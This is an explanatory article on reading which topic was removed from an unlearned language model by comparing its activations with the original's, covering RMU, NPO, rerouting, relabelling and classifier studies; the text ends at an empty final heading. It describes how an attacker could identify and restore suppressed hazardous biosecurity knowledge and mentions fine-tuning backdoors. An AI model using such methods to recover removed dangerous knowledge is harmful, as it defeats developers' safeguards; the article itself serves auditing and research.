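# Reading the removed topic from activation differences between original and unlearned language models

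## What unlearning changes and what it means to name the removed topic

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, and it picks up things its developers may later want removed, such as personal data, passages from copyrighted novels, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. To unlearn a topic, developers train the model a little further with an objective that degrades its performance on that topic and preserves it elsewhere. The unlearned model then behaves like the original on nearly everything.

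Someone who has both the original and unlearned models can compare them, which may reveal what the developers removed. An auditor might want this information to check a developer's account of its own product, and an attacker might want it too. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that owning the original model does not reveal which of its many concepts the provider erased, and that an attacker who finds out can concentrate on the content the provider hoped to suppress. The same reasoning applies to text models.

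### Layers, activations and the difference between two models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token position as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a few dozen layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In this literature, "activation" usually means the residual stream vector after a given layer at a given token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

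Weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed; activations arise afresh for every text. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller and more particular body of text, alters the weights, and the activations shift as a consequence. Feed one text x to both models, take the activation at the same layer and position in each, and subtract:

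δ(x) = h′(x) − h(x)

Here h is the original model's activation, h′ is the unlearned model's, and δ is the difference between them. The subtraction is meaningful only because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store a concept along the same direction, so the difference between their activations would be noise.

### Unlearning with a forget set and a retain set

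Unlearning is fine-tuning with two conflicting aims. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) write the general training objective as minimising the sum of a forget loss on the first set and a weighted retain loss on the second. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes activations on forget texts towards a fixed random vector, while Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability that the model gives to those texts.

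Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They built the biosecurity forget set from PubMed papers. For the retain set, they first collected ordinary biology texts, but found that unlearning worked better with unrelated material because training on related texts tended to bring the unwanted knowledge back. So they used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The training therefore didn't distinguish hazardous virology from textbook virology, and the unlearned model lost introductory virology as well.

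Which layers differ between the two models also depends on the unlearning method. Li and colleagues updated only three adjacent layers, so δ is exactly zero below those layers on any text. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) between the models before and after unlearning stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, then dropped sharply. An observer who inspects only one layer may choose one where the models barely differ.

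*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the field has conflated. Untraining removes the influence of particular documents, ideally leaving a model trained on everything except those documents. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept that the documents exemplify, ideally leaving a model that never saw any instance of it. The paper notes that the forget set usually covers only part of the concept, so it does not uniquely specify what to remove. For example, a forget set of a thousand influenza papers could represent influenza, virology or the life sciences.

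It is hard to grade an observer's answer as right or wrong because what the developers meant to remove, what the forget set contains and what the model can no longer do may all differ. With RMU, the developers meant to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but the model also lost introductory virology knowledge. An observer who answers "virology" therefore describes the loss fairly well but the developers' intention only roughly.

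### WMDP and MMLU

Most studies of hazardous-knowledge unlearning measure success with two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark released by Li and colleagues, has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test would not spread the dangerous knowledge. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), measures retained ability with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Questions on both tests have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

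A good result is a WMDP score near 25% with no change in MMLU. RMU took Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The small MMLU loss can hide a large loss in a single subject such as virology, because a 30-point fall in one of the 57 subjects lowers the average by only about half a point. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still evaluates a new method on both benchmarks, with WMDP's own corpora as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

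WMDP suits people who already know what the model was supposed to lose. Someone who doesn't know the topic could run the original and unlearned models on all 57 MMLU subjects and look for one where the score collapsed. This would probably work for a model that had unlearned virology, and it doesn't require access to activations. It fails when no MMLU subject covers the topic. A model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, for example, would presumably score the same as before. The reason to read activations is therefore to find topics that nobody thought to test, and any elaborate method ought to beat this simple one.

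### What the observer has and lacks

The observer has the weights of both models, and so can run either one on any text and record or alter every activation. The observer does not have the forget set or any hint of the topic. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) assume the same access for a related problem, the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that fine-tuning plants and a secret trigger activates. Their defender has both sets of weights but does not know the trigger, the behaviour or the poisoned training data.

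Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied it to 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject or behaviour, and gave the AI agent interpreting the results no clue about the subject. In their experiments, as in the backdoor work, fine-tuning had added something to the model. Unlearning is supposed to remove something, so we need separate evidence on whether the same tools work for it.

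The no-hint condition is hard to meet. WMDP is so common that anyone familiar with the field would guess "bioweapons or hacking" for an unlabelled unlearned model without looking at its activations, and for published models the guess would often be right. Reading "pathogen" from the activations is stronger evidence when the person or program doing the reading could not have guessed the topic beforehand.

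### Tools for turning a direction into words

An activation difference is a few thousand numbers with no labels. The simplest way to get words from it is the logit lens. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to it directly, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

softmax(W · norm(h))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which the observer sorts. When δ replaces h, the top of the list shows which tokens the change promotes. Tokens such as "virus", "viral" and "capsid" near the top would point to the removed topic, while punctuation and stray word-endings would not.

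The logit lens can miss concepts in earlier layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. Earlier layers may store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation, and later layers can still rotate or amplify it before it reaches the output. The paper also cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails outright on some model families, including BLOOM and OPT. A token list that shows no clear topic is therefore weak evidence that the difference carries none.

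Steering produces text, whereas the logit lens produces a list of tokens. The observer adds a scaled vector to the model's activations as it writes and sees how the text changes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes taking the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adding it at a chosen layer, which can make the model continue a neutral prompt in Shakespearean style. In model diffing, the vector is δ. Minder and colleagues averaged the activation differences over many ordinary texts and added a scaled copy at every position while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used the largest scale that kept the text coherent. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, combines steering with token lists. With an unlearned model, the choice of sign is less obvious. Since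 δ points from having the knowledge to lacking it, subtracting δ may be more informative than adding it.

Both tools need a vector to start from, and an observer without the forget set has to choose blindly which texts to compute it on. Singular vectors avoid that choice because they come from the weights. A layer's weights form matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. Subtract the original's matrix from the unlearned model's to get ΔW, and a standard decomposition splits the result into simple pieces:

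ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far an incoming vector points along v and writes a proportional amount along u, scaled by σ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the top singular vectors, u₁ and v₁, give the output direction the change writes to most strongly and the input direction it responds to most. Where the matrix writes into the residual stream, the observer can apply the logit lens to u₁ or steer with it, as with δ. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries of directions trained on both models' activations at once, serve the same purpose but take far more resources to build.

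### Four outcomes in one invented case

Suppose a developer unlearns virology from a public model, using many virology papers and some encyclopedia articles, and releases the result without saying what it removed. The new model scores near chance on virology questions. An observer who downloads both models could now succeed in four different ways, which studies of unlearned models often do not distinguish.

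The easiest task is detecting that the two models differ, which anyone with both sets of weights can do by subtracting one from the other. Chen and colleagues study a harder version, asking whether a classifier can recognise an unlearned model from its responses alone, on prompts unrelated to the removed topic. The classifier's answer is still just yes or no, so it doesn't identify the topic.

Naming the broad domain means writing "virology", or something close like "viruses and pathogens", without being given the word. "Biology" would be a partial success, and "science" would hardly count.

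A more specific answer names what the forget set contained, for example that it covered reverse genetics and viral vectors but not epidemiology. The biosecurity part of WMDP suggests roughly how specific such an answer could be, with separate categories for viral vector research (228 questions), enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233) and dual-use virology (228). Minder and colleagues score the broad objective and the details separately, because an answer can get the objective right and miss the details. Given a model trained on invented facts about baking cakes, their agent described fine-tuning for technical culinary instruction, which identified the right domain but missed the false facts and earned three points out of five.

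Restoration means getting the unlearned model to answer virology questions again, by more fine-tuning, adversarial prompts or steering. Researchers disagree about how often this works. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations, and these picked the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would break the unlearning, which still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, but they tried it on only two questions. Chen and colleagues, citing later attacks, write that supposedly removed information often comes back after jailbreaking or a small amount of fine-tuning.

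Naming what an unlearned model lost means identifying the domain first, then its contents. Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning does not identify the removed topic, because a classifier can succeed using traits unrelated to it. Chen and colleagues print an RMU-unlearned model's answer to a question about plague, which is a string of fragments that keeps repeating the word "Answer". This damage comes from the unlearning method, so a classifier that had learned to spot it would flag a model stripped of tax law by the same method just as readily.

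Restoration also fails to name the removed topic because whoever attempts it usually knows the topic already. For example, someone who fine-tunes the unlearned model on virology texts and checks its recovery with virology questions must know that virology was removed. If a procedure that didn't use the topic restored the ability, nobody would notice until they happened to ask about viruses. The observer also has little use for a restored model, since they have the original, which answers virology questions well. Restoration can, however, test a name obtained another way. If cancelling one direction in the unlearned model restores virology and leaves chemistry and law unchanged, that is good evidence that the direction concerns virology. But naming the topic doesn't require restoration, since a difference could read out as "virus, viral, pathogen" even if no attack ever recovered a single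 answer.

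## What the unlearning objectives predict about the difference

The loss used for unlearning largely determines whether an activation difference can read out as "virus, viral, pathogen" or only as noise. Much of the answer therefore follows from the loss alone, before anyone runs either model. Nearly every method minimises a sum of the form that Chen and colleagues give:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

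Here θ is the weights, and α is a number the developers choose to balance the two losses. Chen and colleagues treat RMU and NPO as the two main paradigms. RMU's forget loss acts on activations, while NPO's acts on output probabilities. Relabelling and representation rerouting also matter here because *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studied published models of both kinds.

Training moves δ toward the form derived from the loss. Li and colleagues ran RMU for at most 500 gradient steps, so a real δ may still be well short of that form.

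### RMU on forget text

RMU is the easiest case because its loss contains the activations themselves. Li and colleagues pick one layer, ℓ, and define

L_forget = average over forget tokens t of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens t of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

As before, h(t) and h′(t) are the original and unlearned models' activations at token t, both at layer ℓ. The notation ‖·‖² means a vector's squared length, the sum of the squares of its entries. The vector u has length one and random entries. Li and colleagues draw it once, before training, and keep it fixed. It is unrelated to the singular vectors u₁ and u₂. The number c sets the length of the target c·u.

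They searched for the layer separately in each model and ended up with these settings:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Scale c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

Training changes only the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token position separately, in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.

Since h′ = h + δ, both losses can be rewritten in terms of the difference:

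L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖δ(t) − (c·u − h(t))‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖δ(t)‖²

The forget loss reaches zero when δ = c·u − h, so on forget text the difference should approach a random vector minus the original activation. Its positive end, meaning the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for δ, comes from u and should look like noise. Its negative end, read by applying the lens to −δ, contains what the original model represented at that position, including virology when the text is a virology paper.

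Li and colleagues first released a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards a "novice-like" direction. The positive end of a difference from a CUT model might have read out as something like inexperience. Their further experiments showed that the effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so they replaced it with a random one in RMU. RMU's positive end should therefore have no such content.

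Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first axis stand for the topic, the second for everything else the model represents, and the third for the direction of the random target. Suppose that on a forget text the original activation is (4, 1, 0) and the target is (0, 0, 6). If training succeeds completely, then

δ = (0, 0, 6) − (4, 1, 0) = (−4, −1, 6)

The largest positive entry of δ lies on the random axis and the largest negative entry on the topic axis. Reading δ therefore gives whichever tokens line up with the random direction, while reading −δ = (4, 1, −6) gives the topic first. The cosine similarity between −δ and the topic axis is 4/√53, or about 0.55.

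Real activations have thousands of dimensions, where a random vector is nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the topic axis. The cosine between a uniformly random direction in d dimensions and any fixed axis is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096. A target of length 6 would then add or subtract roughly 0.09 on the topic axis, changing −4 to something like −3.91 or −4.09. This error is harmless, but it grows with the target's length c. A target of length 300 would shift the topic coordinate by nearly 5, which matters unless the model's ordinary activations are also much longer. Each token's row of the unembedding matrix also overlaps slightly with u, so subtracting c·u adds a little noise to every logit, and the topic tokens have to stand out above that noise.

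RMU's random vector u isn't uniformly random in direction, either. Li and colleagues sample its entries uniformly between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and u points largely along the all-ones vector. Two such vectors drawn independently have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas two uniformly random directions would have one near 0. If someone unlearns virology from one copy of a model and hacking from another, drawing a new u each time, the positive ends of the two activation differences should still look alike. Finding the same odd tokens in both would therefore be evidence about RMU, not about either topic.

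Later variants change how much of the topic is visible in the difference. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* examines how the coefficient c affects the alignment of forget activations with the random direction. Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original activation's length, which makes the target β‖h‖u (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). The random part is then always β times as long as the original activation, so the scatter should be a similar problem in every model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines.

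*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness* also implements a variant called RSV, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector, h + c·ε. Subtracting h leaves only c·ε, so neither δ nor −δ should reveal the topic, even on forget text. Whether −δ contains the topic thus depends on whether the target includes h, which has little to do with how much the model forgets.

The formula δ = c·u − h holds only at the layer where RMU applies its loss. RMU doesn't change the weights of later layers, but those layers receive inputs unlike their usual ones, and the loss doesn't constrain their outputs. The prediction is therefore clearest at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, where the loss is applied, but the logit lens is least reliable that early in the network.

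On forget text, the negative end is just the original model's activation, which anyone with the text and the original model can compute without an unlearned model. An observer who had the forget set could also learn the topic by reading it. The negative end is therefore informative only if some of it also appears on text chosen without knowing the topic.

### Generic text and the effect of a small leak

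RMU's retain loss is the mean squared length of δ on retain text, so minimising it pushes towards zero the quantity that the observer hopes to read. With α at 1,200, a deviation on retain text adds as much to the total loss as a deviation on forget text with 1,200 times its squared length. The retain set, Wikitext, is also close to what most people would pick as generic text.

Li and colleagues report results that fit this prediction. On Yi-34B, activation lengths on forget text rose sharply after about 200 steps, while lengths on ordinary biology and programming text, which the loss never used, stayed close to the original model's. But similar lengths are only weak evidence that δ is small, since two vectors of the same length can point in different directions. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can often recognise an unlearned model from its activations on unrelated prompts, so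 δ isn't exactly zero on those prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan write down the identity that explains why something usually leaks through. For a weight matrix that multiplies an activation a, the outputs of the two models differ by

W_post · a − W_base · a = ΔW · a

The weight change ΔW applies to every text. It produces no difference only if the activation a has no component along any input direction to which ΔW responds, and ordinary activations rarely meet this condition. The retain loss makes the resulting difference small but does not eliminate it.

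To see what a small leak does, return to the example and average δ over generic text, as the Activation Difference Lens does. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 concerns the topic. On those passages δ is (−4, −1, 6). On the other 999 it is (0, 0, 0.1), a leak of 0.1 along the random axis. The averages are:

- topic: −4/1,000 = −0.004
- everything else: −1/1,000 = −0.001
- random: (6 + 999 × 0.1)/1,000 ≈ 0.106

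The random coordinate was 1.5 times the size of the topic coordinate on forget text, and now it is about 26 times the size. The cosine similarity between the reversed average and the topic axis falls from 0.55 to about 0.04, so an observer reading the average with either sign would mostly see noise.

This happens because the leak occurs in nearly every passage and the topic in almost none. With a rare topic but no leak, the average would be (−0.004, −0.001, 0.006), which is the forget-text difference shrunk a thousandfold, and the observer could scale it back up. Even a leak of 0.006, a thousandth of the target's length, would double the random coordinate.

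The example assumes that only the random part leaks, which the loss doesn't guarantee. Suppose the weight change acts as a single switch that writes one fixed vector when it detects something like the forget set. That vector would be the random target minus the average forget activation, so any leak would be a faint copy of the whole difference. A copy one-sixtieth as strong, (−0.067, −0.017, 0.1), gives the same leak of 0.1 on the random axis, but the average over generic text becomes about (−0.071, −0.018, 0.106). The topic is then as visible as it was on forget text. If the network instead removes the topic in proportion to how much of it is present, generic passages have nothing to remove, and only the random part leaks. Both arrangements can bring the loss close to zero, so only experiments can show which one training produces.

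Averaging is also a poor choice when the sample contains the topic. δ has length √53, about 7.3, on topic passages and 0.1 elsewhere. The ten topic passages in a sample of 10,000 would therefore have the longest δ, and the observer could read them to find what they have in common. This works even for RSV, whose difference should contain no topic direction. It fails when the sample has no passages on the topic, which is likely for a topic as narrow as one person's biography.

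Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into narrow fine-tuning weakened the traces they could read. On generic text, the retain set that most unlearning methods include acts much like that unrelated data.

### Representation rerouting

A random target isn't the only way to displace an activation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted models that break off in the middle of a harmful answer. They considered RMU's loss, but found that its scale needed a lot of tuning and that a random vector was neither necessary nor the best choice. Their method, representation rerouting, uses this forget loss instead:

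L_forget = average of ReLU(cos(h, h′))

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The loss is therefore lowest once the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and turning it further away doesn't reduce the loss. The retain loss is again the distance between h′ and h on retain text.

At right angles, h · h′ = 0, and so δ · h = −‖h‖². The difference must therefore contain the whole of the original activation with a minus sign, plus some vector at right angles to it, which the loss leaves open. For the original activation (4, 1, 0) in the example, any of these new activations would bring the loss to zero:

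- (0, 0, 6), with difference (−4, −1, 6), the same as under RMU
- (−1, 4, 0), with difference (−5, 3, 0), so the positive end reads as ordinary content
- (1, −4, 0), with difference (−3, −5, 0), where the topic is no longer the largest negative entry

The third case arises because the loss applies to the whole activation, including the parts unrelated to the topic. Averaging over many forget texts should help, since they share the topic but vary in other ways. The negative end is still the place to look for the topic.

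The topic a readout would name is less clear. Zou and colleagues built their forget set from many kinds of harmful responses, so the common element is harmfulness rather than a single subject. A readout such as "illegal, weapon, steal" would be correct, but it would not look like a domain like virology. Their retain set included UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instruction conversations, so an observer who uses everyday chat as generic text would be looking where training held δ closest to zero.

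Zou and colleagues also mention, as future work, sending harmful activations to a refusal direction or to the end-of-text token. The positive end would then be readable as a refusal ("I cannot") or as that token, but it would be the same whatever topic the developers had removed.

### NPO

NPO never mentions activations, so its predictions are looser. It grew out of gradient ascent, the crude method of training a model to do worse at predicting the forget texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent soon wrecks the whole model, because the push never weakens, even on text the model can no longer produce. Their replacement is

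L_NPO = (2/β) · average over forget pairs (x, y) of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

A forget pair consists of a prompt x and the response y that the model should no longer give. The probability of y after x is π_θ(y|x) under the model in training and π_ref(y|x) under the frozen original model. The loss falls as π_θ(y|x) drops relative to π_ref(y|x), and the positive number β controls how quickly the push to lower π_θ(y|x) fades.

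Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied, for each pair, by a weight

2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight drops to about 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.002 once it is a thousand times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The activation difference should therefore be moderate under NPO, but large and mostly damage under prolonged gradient ascent.

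The loss acts on output probabilities, so the clearest prediction concerns the last layer. Write w_k for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token k, and p_k for the probability the model gives that token. Ignoring the final normalisation, one training step at the position just before a forgotten token y moves the activation along

−w_y + Σ p_k w_k

The negative end of the difference holds the forgotten token, and the positive end holds a mixture of all the tokens the model already gave high probability there, weighted by those probabilities. NPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, but it drops the better one and so has no preferred answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) also notes that NPO doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

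When unlearning makes a token less likely, the tokens that replace it may well belong to the same topic. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) raises this objection to any method that simply negates the loss. When completing a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" raises that of "Hermione". Both the positive and negative directions of the activation difference would then relate to Harry Potter, which makes the topic easier to name but the sign nearly useless.

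Eldan and Russinovich pointed out that most words in a forget text have nothing to do with its topic. If the text has a character say "My name is Harry", negating the loss teaches the model to mishandle "my name is". If the difference is averaged over whole documents, its negative end under NPO could be full of common words, unless the retain loss repairs the damage to ordinary language. With a retain loss added, Zhang and colleagues' models answered forgotten questions in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong names. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates while NPO removes the facts. If so, the difference should be concentrated on names and other specifics.

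Zhang and colleagues' retain losses constrain only the model's outputs, through its predictions on retain text or the distance between its output probabilities and the original's. Middle-layer activations on generic text can therefore change freely as long as the later layers compensate, or they can stay as they were. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, argue that losses of this kind may suppress a concept in the model's outputs while it survives in the representations. Their evidence is that 32 steps of further fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap for SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. This evidence is indirect, since a model could also relearn quickly from related knowledge it was meant to keep. But if Tang and Khanna are right, the topic is present in both h and h′, so the subtraction cancels it and the middle-layer difference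 would show little of it.

The difference also depends on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author biographies, where the model must forget some authors and keep the rest. Because both sets consist of author biographies, the difference should not be expected to contain the idea of an author biography. At best it would contain the names and details of the forgotten authors.

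### Relabelling

Eldan and Russinovich's own solution was to give the model something else to predict. To make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model not trained on the books would have predicted at each token. They made this estimate in two ways and combined the results.

First, they trained the model further on the books, which gave a "reinforced" model that sees Harry Potter everywhere. Tokens whose logits rose during this extra training probably owe something to the books, so they lowered those logits in the original model's predictions:

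v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here each v is the list of logits for the next token, and α is a positive number, distinct from the retain weight.

Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its predictions.

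Fine-tuning then trained the model on the original text, with these generic predictions as the labels. For example, after a passage that mentions Ron and Hermione, the label might be "Jack" where the book has "Harry".

At the last layer, a training step towards a label g moves the activation along w_g − Σ p_k w_k. This reverses the roles of the two ends under NPO, so the positive end holds the chosen replacement and the negative end holds what the model predicted before unlearning, which on these texts is often Harry Potter.

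The output probabilities that Eldan and Russinovich report for one prompt, "Harry Potter studies", follow this pattern. Over 120 steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 0.22 to 0, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The negative end therefore identifies the topic, while the positive end is a word that could follow almost anything. But these are output probabilities for a single prompt that contains the hero's name, so they are weak evidence about the middle layers. Some positive ends could reveal more, since a model that has learned to output "Mystic Academy" is still producing text about a school of magic.

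The labels are the main protection for generic text. When a passage contains nothing specific to the books, its labels are close to what the model would have predicted, so training on it barely changes the model. The activation difference on ordinary prose should therefore be small but, unlike RMU, the method has no loss term that penalizes changes to the activations.

### Predictions by method

The entries below are derived from the losses, not measured. "Negative" means the observer should reverse the difference and read −δ.

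| Method | Difference on forget text | Difference on generic text | Sign to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and Adaptive RMU | Random vector minus the original activation, at the trained layer | Near zero; a leak along the random vector can swamp the topic in an average | Negative; the positive end is noise |
| RSV | Random vector only | Near zero | Neither; rank passages by the length of δ |
| Representation rerouting | Minus the original activation, plus an unspecified vector at right angles to it | Near zero, above all on ordinary chat | Negative; the positive end is unpredictable |
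| NPO | Last layer: forgotten tokens down, likely alternatives up. Middle layers: possibly little of the topic | Small at the output; unconstrained in the middle layers | Negative first, then positive, which may also name the topic |
| Relabelling | Last layer: topic words down, generic replacements up | Small, though no loss term holds activations in place | Negative; the positive end shows the replacements |

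## Classifier studies of activations on unrelated text

RMU's retain loss should keep activations on generic text almost unchanged, but an observer who doesn't know the removed topic has only generic text to test. Chen and colleagues tested whether activations on such text change at all by training classifiers to distinguish an unlearned model's activations from the original's, then applying them to prompts unrelated to the removed topic.

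### The experiment

They applied RMU and NPO to four open chat models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B (the last number is the model's size in billions of weights). The target was the WMDP topics, and this made eight unlearned models. Both methods lowered the WMDP scores. As a side effect, RMU lowered MMLU scores by at most 4 points, while NPO lowered them by between 5 points (Qwen2.5-14B) and 31 points (Yi-34B).

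The prompts came from WMDP, MMLU and the UltraChat collection of ordinary conversations. Each model generated a free-form answer to every question. For each new token, Chen and colleagues recorded the last layer's activation after normalisation, which is the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits. They joined the vectors from each answer into a single list, which for Zephyr-7B has 409,600 numbers (4,096 for each of 100 tokens).

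The classifier is a small neural network that takes this list and returns "original" or "unlearned". The main text describes two layers, but the appendix gives four, with outputs of 1,024, 256, 128 and 2 numbers. The training data were answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions, each labelled with the model that wrote it. Each test used 355 new questions. The training data included no UltraChat prompts, so testing on UltraChat also shows whether the classifier works on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

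Accuracy of the activation classifiers, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | RMU: WMDP | RMU: MMLU | RMU: UltraChat | NPO: WMDP | NPO: MMLU | NPO: UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.72% | 98.59% | 99.15% | 100% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.72% | 99.44% | 100% | 100% | 99.44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.59% | 98.31% | 99.15% | 99.86% | 99.44% | 99.44% |
| Yi-34B | 100% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.72% | 99.86% | 99.86% |

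The figures are consistent with a test of 710 answers, one from each model per question, so the lowest would correspond to only 12 mistakes. For comparison, a classifier given only the text of the answers to MMLU questions scored between 53.68% (Zephyr-7B) and 95.77% (Yi-34B) under RMU, and at least 98.87% under NPO.

Chen and colleagues report that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but they base this on the text classifiers. Activation accuracy is too close to 100% in every model to show a trend, and the second-largest model has the lowest activation scores for RMU on WMDP and MMLU. Even for text the trend is inconsistent, since Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly below Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. The models also differ in more than size, such as in the scale c of RMU's random target, which ranged from 6.5 for Zephyr-7B to 460 for Qwen2.5-14B.

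A classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy even when the activation difference is very small. Suppose unlearning shifts the activations along some direction by half their standard deviation. The best threshold on a single token would identify the model about 60% of the time. Averaging over 100 independent tokens leaves the shift unchanged but divides the standard deviation by 10, so the shift becomes five standard deviations and the threshold is right 99.4% of the time. Tokens within an answer are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but the classifier can also combine thousands of directions. The accuracies therefore establish that a classifier can learn a difference on unrelated prompts, but not that the difference is large enough to read.

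### What the classifier may be responding to

The difference δ compares two models on the same text. Here each model wrote its own answer, so the fortieth vectors from the two models usually belong to different words. The classifier could therefore have partly learned the models' choice of words.

The near-perfect scores for NPO are almost certainly due to general damage to the models, which is easy to detect, so they are little evidence about the removed topic. Given an MMLU question, the NPO version of Yi-34B produced a string of placeholder tokens that ordinary text never contains, and the NPO version of Zephyr-7B wrote a few commas and articles. Across 3,000 MMLU questions, the word overlap between the answers of Yi-34B's NPO version and the original's was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. A retain loss should have kept the answers to such questions close to the original's, so it was evidently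 too weak in these runs.

RMU left the answers fluent, though the overlap for Yi-34B was only 0.25. The best evidence that the RMU classifiers use more than wording comes from Zephyr-7B. On MMLU, the text classifier was close to guessing while the activation classifier scored 98.59%, so the activations contain information that the text classifier could not detect in the words. Running both models on identical text would have settled this, but Chen and colleagues don't report that test.

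MMLU is partly related to WMDP because it includes virology, which RMU is known to damage. UltraChat is the cleaner test, and the activation classifiers were at least 99.15% accurate on it.

Chen and colleagues argue that an adversary can't be assumed to have prompts about the removed topic, so they test on unrelated prompts. But half of the answers they trained on were responses to WMDP questions. When they changed that share to 25% and 75% for the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B, the activation classifiers' accuracy stayed between 98.59% and 100%. They report no activation classifier trained without any WMDP answers, so it is unclear whether an adversary without prompts about the removed topic could train one.

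For Llama-3.1-8B under RMU, a text classifier trained only on MMLU answers scored 79.72% on new MMLU answers, compared with 78.87% for one trained on an equal mix of WMDP and MMLU answers. This suggests that the WMDP answers were unnecessary for training. Training only on WMDP answers reduced accuracy on MMLU to 51.83%.

That last number is weak evidence that what leaks into generic text under RMU is not a faint copy of the change on forget text. If it were, a classifier trained on forget text might be expected to recognise it, and this one didn't. But the classifier was trained only on gibberish and fluent answers, so its threshold may be far too high to detect a slight change of the same kind. It was also trained on text, and the same comparison on activations would be more informative.

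### Where the two models separate

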